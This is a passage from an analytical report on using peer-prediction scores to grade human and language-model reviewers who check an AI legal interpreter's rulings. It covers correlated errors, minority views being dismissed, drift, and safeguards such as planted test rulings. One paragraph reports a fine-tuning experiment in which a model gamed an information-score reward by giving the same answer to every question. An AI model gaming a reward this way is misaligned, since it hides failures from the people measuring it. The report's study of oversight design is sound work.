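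Shared mistakes also distort peer prediction scores. If two models are each wrong on 20% of rulings and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.16 = 10.3%. The table shows the effect on scores under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts accidental agreement, when 90% of rulings are faithful.

| Two reviewers | Both wrong | Matches on the same ruling | Points per case |
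|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent errors | 4% | 68% | 0.065 |
| Right 80% of the time, correlated errors | 10.3% | 80.5% | 0.190 |
| Never wrong | 0% | 100% | 0.180 |

The correlated models earn almost three times as much as equally accurate independent reviewers, and slightly more than a pair of reviewers who never make a mistake. Perfect reviewers report D on only 10% of rulings, so a large part of their agreement counts as accidental. A perfect human reviewer compared with one of these models would earn only 0.108 points a case.

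Choosing models from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.389 for models from different families, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

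Accuracy often matters more than diversity. If two models on the legal panel were each right 80% of the time, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the share of rulings they both got wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but raising their accuracy to 85% would lower the share to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The organiser could ask each model separately whether the ruling is faithful and whether it departs. A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself, and two models that do so on the same ruling share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim on ten rulings out of 100, and also both accept the true claim on six of those ten. The organiser can detect those six errors but can't distinguish the other four from correct agreement. The test would also miss the errors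 of a panel that consistently followed a mistaken manual.

Pairwise correlations can also make a large panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that, on open-ended problems, they all fail together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations would predict. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right. The same science questions showed both patterns depending on the answer format, so asking for written answers may make shared failures more common.

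Models still make many mistakes on legal questions, and different models could make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions whose answers legal experts had approved. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct.

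### Training on a score and describing it in a prompt

A scoring rule can influence a model in two ways. A developer can train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, which can work even if the model doesn't understand the rule. Or the developer can describe the rule in a prompt and leave the model to work out how to respond.

The evidence for training is stronger. It includes Qiu and colleagues' experiment and *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which three small models answered mathematics questions in turn. Feng, Zhang and colleagues treated the last answer, which the model wrote after seeing the others, as a substitute for the truth. The text score then determined how strongly each earlier model trained on its own answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests.

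Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward to train a model not to change its answers to please the user. Each true-or-false question came with a user's opinion. They generated 64 answers to each question from one model, each with a prediction of how others would answer, and scored them against one another. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed under pressure from the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

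The method had little effect on that test for three of the four other models they tried. Theoretical guarantees also didn't reliably predict what worked. Witkowski and Parkes's robust serum makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups, but training on it didn't significantly reduce sycophancy. The Peer Truth Serum has a weaker guarantee but worked about as well as the original. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why.

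When the researchers rewarded only the information score, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. This looked like a large fall in sycophancy under the training prompt, because a model that always answers "true" never changes its answer. They noticed the failure because accuracy had dropped to about 50%, which they could measure only because they knew the correct answers. They warn that even training that works as intended would preserve any mistaken belief the model already held.

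Describing the rule in a prompt seems to do much less. Mytsyk and colleagues told the model in their training prompt that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. Before any training, the model changed its answer about 26% of the time with this prompt and 23% of the time with an ordinary one. The comparison covers only one small model and 100 questions, but it gives no sign that the description alone made the model more honest.

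In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested how prompts affect language models' choices in two simpler settings. In one, the highest bidder wins an auction but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth to you is best whatever others do. In the other, students rank schools, and an honest ranking is always best. Models from four families still made mistakes. Prompts to think about other participants' beliefs or plan through later rounds made their choices worse overall. Prompts that set out the possible payoffs roughly halved the models' departures from honesty, and a brief explanation of why honesty was safe reduced errors in school rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%.

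Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose older models that still made mistakes, and more capable models were already almost perfectly honest in these games. But most peer-prediction mechanisms are harder to reason about, because honesty is a judge's best choice only if enough of the other judges are honest too. A model that works out its best report from the payments has to consider what the other judges believe, and that kind of reasoning made the older models' choices worse.

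A developer could instead tell the model that honest answers earn the highest reward, as researchers told people in many experiments. But a capable model might check the calculation and find that on some panels it would earn more by always writing F.

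## Could these methods score reviewers of an AI legal interpreter?

No organisation appears to have used peer prediction to score people who review an AI's legal rulings. This section's design, its numbers and the conclusions drawn from them are original reasoning based on the panel example, but the evidence about lawyers, jurors and language models comes from published studies.

### A panel of thirty

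Suppose an organiser has 30 reviewers and 200 rulings, and assigns six reviewers at random to each ruling. That makes 1,200 reports, or 40 per reviewer. Each reviewer reads the ruling alone, reports F or D, and predicts what share of the other five will report D. As before, 90% of rulings are faithful. Reviewers are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts accidental agreement, suits this panel best. It doesn't require the organiser to know any probabilities or the reviewers to share a prior. The Bayesian truth serum needs a common prior and, with these probabilities, at least 12 reviewers per ruling. Kong's determinant mechanism compares two reviewers on the rulings they both review, and a typical pair here has only seven in common.

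The organiser compares each reviewer with all her colleagues. A careful reviewer's expected score is still 0.065 points a ruling, but her 40 rulings include only about four departures, so her actual average for the round will typically differ from that by about 0.043.

| | After one round (40 rulings each) | After five rounds (200 rulings each) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a careful reviewer outscores one who answers at random | 88% | Over 99% |
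| Chance that a reviewer who is right 80% of the time outscores one who is right 70% of the time | 64% | 79% |

If one of the 30 reviewers answered at random, a careful reviewer would still get the lowest score in a single round about 70% of the time. Burrell and Schoenebeck found a similar weakness in most of the payments they tested. Pay would also be erratic. If the organiser paid $1,540 a point to cover $100 of reading time per file, careful reviewers would average $4,000 a round, but their pay would typically vary by about $2,700, and two of the 30 would owe money.

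A score therefore measures how much a reviewer's reports have in common with her colleagues' on the same rulings, beyond what chance would produce. A low score becomes a fairly reliable sign of carelessness after several rounds. The score measures accuracy only if her colleagues' shared view of the charter is right.

### How far lawyers agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less. The panel in the example has an alpha of about 0.17.

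In several studies, multiple lawyers rated the same material. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each excerpt from an AI system's technical documentation complied with the European Union's AI Act. Annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) judged whether a simplified legal text kept the meaning of the original, which is close to judging faithfulness. For *LEXam* (2025), three Swiss-trained experts graded 50 answers to law exam questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded the same 15 answers to questions written for a mock Thai bar exam.

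| What the lawyers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Compliance with the AI Act (*AIReg-Bench*) | Alpha 0.65 |
| Whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning (*JUDGEBERT*) | Alpha 0.10 |
| Swiss exam answers (*LEXam*) | Weighted kappa 0.49 (a similar measure) |
| Thai exam, ten answers to two questions (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | Alpha 0.75 |
| Thai exam, five answers to the third question (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | Alpha −0.34 |

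The scales differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. An alpha of 0.65 on the panel would be high agreement, but it could mean either that reviewers work independently and are right about 96% of the time or that they all follow the same mistaken manual.

The Thai result shows how lawyers can disagree without anyone being careless. On three of the answers to the third question, the candidate reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of the code that decided the matter. The grading rules include no guidance on how serious that omission is. One examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. On the remaining 12 answers, the three examiners agreed about as well as a panel of three leading language models did.

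Judges can also share a bias. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) revisited an experiment in which 61 American federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas law capped the victim's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska law would have given her $750,000. Only 52% of the judges' decisions matched the answer that the experiment counted as correct. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%.

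The researchers varied the facts to create eight versions of the case. In one version, only 18% of the judges gave the answer counted as correct. Two judges picked at random from those who decided that version would have agreed about 70% of the time, mostly on the answer counted as wrong. However, Posner and Saran doubt that all the answers counted as wrong were mistakes. One of the legal tests left the judges some discretion, and they may have thought the cap was unjust.

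### Checking the assumptions

The scoring rule assumes that nobody can tell rulings apart before reading them. The closest evidence on this assumption comes from He and colleagues, who asked five language models whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule about recognising universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, that happened in over 85% of scenarios.

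Clauses of a charter probably vary just as much. The organiser could score reviewers separately on each clause, but if the 200 rulings were split evenly among ten clauses, each reviewer would see only four rulings per clause. Sorting disputes into two broad groups, such as routine and hard, is more realistic.

Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because reviewers may share training, a dislike of certain outcomes, or a tendency to be swayed by good writing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model set-ups as judges on 15 cases that had divided appeal courts. They had other models write arguments for both sides and assigned the writers to sides at random. The stronger writer typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. If reviewers read the parties' submissions, the quality of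 the advocacy could become a shared cue like those Gao and colleagues studied.

It is also doubtful that reviewers share a common prior, though this scoring rule doesn't require one. In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran found that language models and law students tended to follow precedent, while professional judges were also swayed by sympathy for a party. A panel of judges and recent graduates might therefore contain two schools of thought before anyone had discussed the charter.

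Reviewers on a standing panel will also talk to each other. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) reconvened the same online juries under new pseudonyms to judge similar cases. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. Pooling jurors' views without discussion made decisions less consistent. The organiser could collect sealed reports before allowing discussion, but what reviewers learned from it could still influence their reports in the next round.

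The assumption that reviewers have no stake in the result is easier to test. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, analysed 6.2 million votes by volunteer jurors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The jurors, who were buyers and sellers themselves, decided disputes between other buyers and sellers. They earned the same points whether or not they voted with the majority, so the points gave them no reason to favour either side.

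Jurors who were sellers were about four percentage points more likely than buyers to side with the seller in the same case. The gap was as large as 23 points among jurors with no experience, but it had shrunk 95% by the time they had a typical amount of experience. Kwan and colleagues estimate that the bias changed at most 2% of outcomes. They also found that jurors became more biased after seeing their own side lose cases they thought it should have won. Agreement scores could have the same effect, because reviewers would learn from them how often the majority rejects their views.

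On the legal panel, a reviewer who perceives F but reports D gives up about $135 on average. Suppose an expert re-examines any ruling that gets at least three Ds. Her false report then has about a 20% chance of triggering a re-examination that wouldn't otherwise happen. If she values that re-examination at more than about $675, she does better by lying. A friend of an expelled member could easily value it that much, so the organiser should screen reviewers for conflicts of interest.

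### If language models sit on the panel

A model may give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 cases that had split American appeal courts to three models, asking each model about each case 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

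A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, phrasing each question in nine ways. Small changes, such as asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered, could reverse the answer. At best, the models' answers correlated moderately with ordinary readers' judgments.

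Arbel and Hoffman reply that this instability varies widely between questions. An earlier test used 2,000 rewordings of each of five questions from heavily contested appeals. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict at most 3% of the time on two questions but between 28% and 52% of the time on two others. They add that a typical person's answer was about as far from the average human answer as the models' answers were.

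Newer models look much more consistent when the law gives a definite answer. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the answer counted as correct in all 200 runs. But the question was fairly simple, so the result doesn't show that these models would be consistent on cases that divide appeal judges.

The panel's organiser can manage random instability by asking the same model several times and in several ways. Shared leanings are a worse problem than instability. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of questions but with the court on only 46% to 54%. The researchers point out that the summaries may have tilted the questions towards one side. Even so, a peer-prediction score would have counted the models' agreement as a sign of good work.

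### How a minority school disappears

Suppose the organiser pays reviewers for simple agreement and dismisses the three lowest scorers after each round. Of the 30 reviewers, 21 think the charter's wording governs, and nine think the drafters' intentions do. The two theories give different answers on 20% of rulings. If everyone applies their theory perfectly and earns $10 for each match, the majority averages $9.38 per ruling and the minority $8.55.

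The table shows roughly how many of the nine would remain. The last two columns assume that reviewers misapply their own theory 10% of the time, so some of the majority also lose their places.

| Rounds completed | No mistakes, all replacements from the majority | 10% mistakes, all replacements from the majority | 10% mistakes, 30% of replacements from the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
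| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | Fewer than 1 | 3 |

The process speeds up because each dismissal leaves the remaining minority reviewers with fewer colleagues who agree with them. The panel's average agreement also rises every round, so the organiser would see steady improvement in the records even if the minority's theory is right and the panel is getting worse.

Subtracting accidental agreement doesn't reliably prevent this. If both schools find departures in 20% of rulings and make no mistakes, the majority averages 0.26 points and the minority 0.18. But if the majority finds departures in 10% and the minority finds those and another 20%, the minority averages more, 0.22 to 0.17. Which school survives then depends partly on how often it finds fault with the AI, and that rate doesn't show whether it reads the charter correctly.

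Something similar can happen when an organiser chooses language models as reviewers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 models grade the Thai answers. On the three disputed ones, 22 models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently graded like the strict one. The three models that the researchers examined most closely mentioned the missing section every time, but treated it as less serious. An organiser who picked models for their agreement with the examiners as a group would tend to filter out any model that graded like the strict examiner.

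### When every reading drifts together

Reviewers' views can also shift together, for example if they learn the charter mainly from the AI's past rulings and gradually come to accept its habits. Suppose that each year they stop recognising another tenth of the rulings that the original panel would have called departures, and start objecting to an equal number that the original panel would have called faithful. They still apply their current understanding correctly 80% of the time.

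| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often two reviewers match | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement minus accidental agreement | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Reviewer's accuracy by the original reading | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| Chance that she reports D on an original departure | 80% | 50% | 20% |

After ten years, reviewers are less likely to object to a ruling that would have counted as a departure at the start than to one that would have counted as faithful, but their scores haven't changed. Their predictions of each other's reports wouldn't reveal the shift either, because everyone's expectations would change along with their reports.

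The organiser could detect the drift by slipping old rulings back into the files. If six current reviewers each judged 20 of the original departures, the share of Ds would be about 50% after five years instead of 80%, a drop far too large to be chance. The test would cost about $12,000 in reading time. It would show that the panel's reading had changed, but not whether the new reading was a mistake or a better understanding of the charter.

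### What the scores are good for

The reports would be most useful for deciding which rulings an expert should read. In a typical round, about 20 of the 200 rulings depart.

| Send a ruling to the expert if | Rulings sent | Departures among them |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 6 reviewers report D | 82 | 20.0 |
| At least 3 report D | 37 | 19.7 |
| At least 4 report D | 21 | 18.0 |
| The organiser draws it at random | 37 | 3.7 |

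With a threshold of three, the expert reads fewer than a fifth of the rulings and sees nearly every departure. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If their training led them all to overlook a certain kind of departure, a ruling with that departure would reach the expert only about 10% of the time, the same rate as a faithful ruling.

The predictions could reveal private dissent. Normally, a reviewer who perceives D predicts that about 38% of her colleagues will report it, but the only reviewer to find the drafters' definition of "hearing" would predict about 20%. Reporting D with such a low prediction suggests that she thinks she has seen something others will miss, and the organiser could send that ruling to the expert whatever the other five said.

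She would still need a reason to write D, since F pays her about $185 more on average. The organiser could offer a $300 bonus for any D that includes a quoted clause and that the expert upholds. If she is 90% sure the expert will agree, the bonus is worth $270 to her. It would hardly tempt a reviewer who perceives F, because she thinks there is less than a 3% chance that the ruling departs. But it would not help a reviewer whose theory the expert rejects.

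More specific questions can also make the reports more useful. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers' agreement on whether an AI's answers were correct improved by 11% when they rated each point separately instead of the whole answer. Their agreement on relevance stayed low. The panel's form could ask separately about misquotations, missed clauses and the reading of the disputed word. Scores would be most meaningful for misquotations and missed clauses, where the schools have little reason to disagree.

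These methods couldn't certify that a ruling is legally correct, that the panel's theory of interpretation is right, or that the AI is faithful to the charter. Experience with human decisions suggests that organisations may claim such things anyway. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had staff lawyers check a random 5–10% of draft decisions. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Daniel Ho, David Ames and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 of the board's cases and concluded that its advertised accuracy rate of 94% was wrong. Ames, who used to run the review office, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in a statement carried by Medical Xpress in 2019. The US Government Accountability Office later found that the board still hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

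### Three safeguards and their costs

The organiser could plant rulings that contain errors every school would recognise, such as a misquoted clause. If 20 of the 200 files had planted errors, each reviewer would see about four. A careful reviewer would catch at least three 82% of the time, and someone answering at random would do so 6% of the time. Someone who always wrote F would catch none.

Plants would also give reviewers more reason to read the files. They would raise the share of files with departures from 10% to 19%, and the average score for honest work from 0.065 to 0.111, so the organiser could pay about $900 a point instead of $1,540. But reviewers would check 20 fewer real rulings, experts would have to write convincing errors, and reviewers might learn to look for misquotations and little else. The organiser should tell reviewers that some files are plants, and must make sure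 that no party receives one as a real ruling.

Training two groups of reviewers separately would guard against shared mistakes. Suppose one group learns from the manual and the other from the drafters' letters, each is right on 85% of rulings as before, and their errors are independent. If each group follows its source exactly, they disagree on about 51 of the 200 rulings. An expert who settled those correctly would leave four or five wrong verdicts, compared with 30 on a panel that used only one source. The organiser would have to pay for a second training programme and 51 expert readings, and would need some reason to believe the sources' errors were independent.

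Finally, the organiser could have an expert read ten of a low-scoring reviewer's files, instead of letting scores decide who stays. Doing this for the three lowest scorers would take 30 expert readings a round, and some careless reviewers would keep their places for longer. But a minority reviewer could show that she had read the files and had reasons for her answers. She could also gain experience, which was associated with much less bias on Taobao.

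Low scorers could also work alongside a colleague. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial in which half the food inspectors in the county that includes Seattle spent one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting with a randomly chosen partner, with each scoring violations independently. They recorded 17–19% more violations, and inspectors became more consistent with one another. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came from inspectors previously reluctant to cite violations. Pairing might help a panel whose members write F too readily, though it would take up a fifth of their working week and could spread a shared mistake faster.

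### The case for and the case against

The best argument for these methods is that most alternatives are worse at finding ordinary errors. A flat fee with no checks gives nobody a reason to read, and an expert who reads rulings at random has to read half of them to find half the departures. The panel can point an expert to 37 rulings that include almost all the departures its members can recognise. It needs no answer key, and it leaves a record of dissent that a single expert would not.

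The panel's cost weakens this argument. The panel reads 1,200 files to save the expert from reading about 163, so it saves money only if an hour of the expert's time costs more than seven times as much as an hour of a reviewer's. With three reviewers per ruling and a threshold of two Ds, the break-even ratio falls below four, and the expert would still see about 18 of the 20 departures. Language models could do the reading far more cheaply, but they are more likely to make the same errors as each other.

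The best argument against scoring reviewers this way is that the scores are least informative when the panel matters most. It doesn't take 30 people to discover that the AI misquoted a clause. A panel is more valuable when the charter is unclear, but a low score may then mean carelessness, a rare insight or a different theory of law. If money or jobs depend on the score, reviewers have a reason to hide such insights and abandon such theories. They then agree more often, and the organiser may mistake this for greater accuracy.

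That argument rules out using the scores to dismiss reviewers or to prove that the AI is faithful. It is much weaker against using the reports to choose which rulings an expert reads, because an unusual opinion then draws more attention to the ruling without penalising the reviewer. For the same reason, the organiser should pay reviewers mainly a flat fee, with expert checks and planted rulings, and keep peer scores as a warning sign.

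An organisation could test part of this before relying on it. The veterans' board, for instance, already tracks what happens to its decisions in a higher court. Reviewers could report on a sample of draft decisions, and researchers could later check whether high scorers had better predicted which ones the court would overturn. The court can be wrong too, and only some decisions reach it, but its judgments would at least come from outside the panel.
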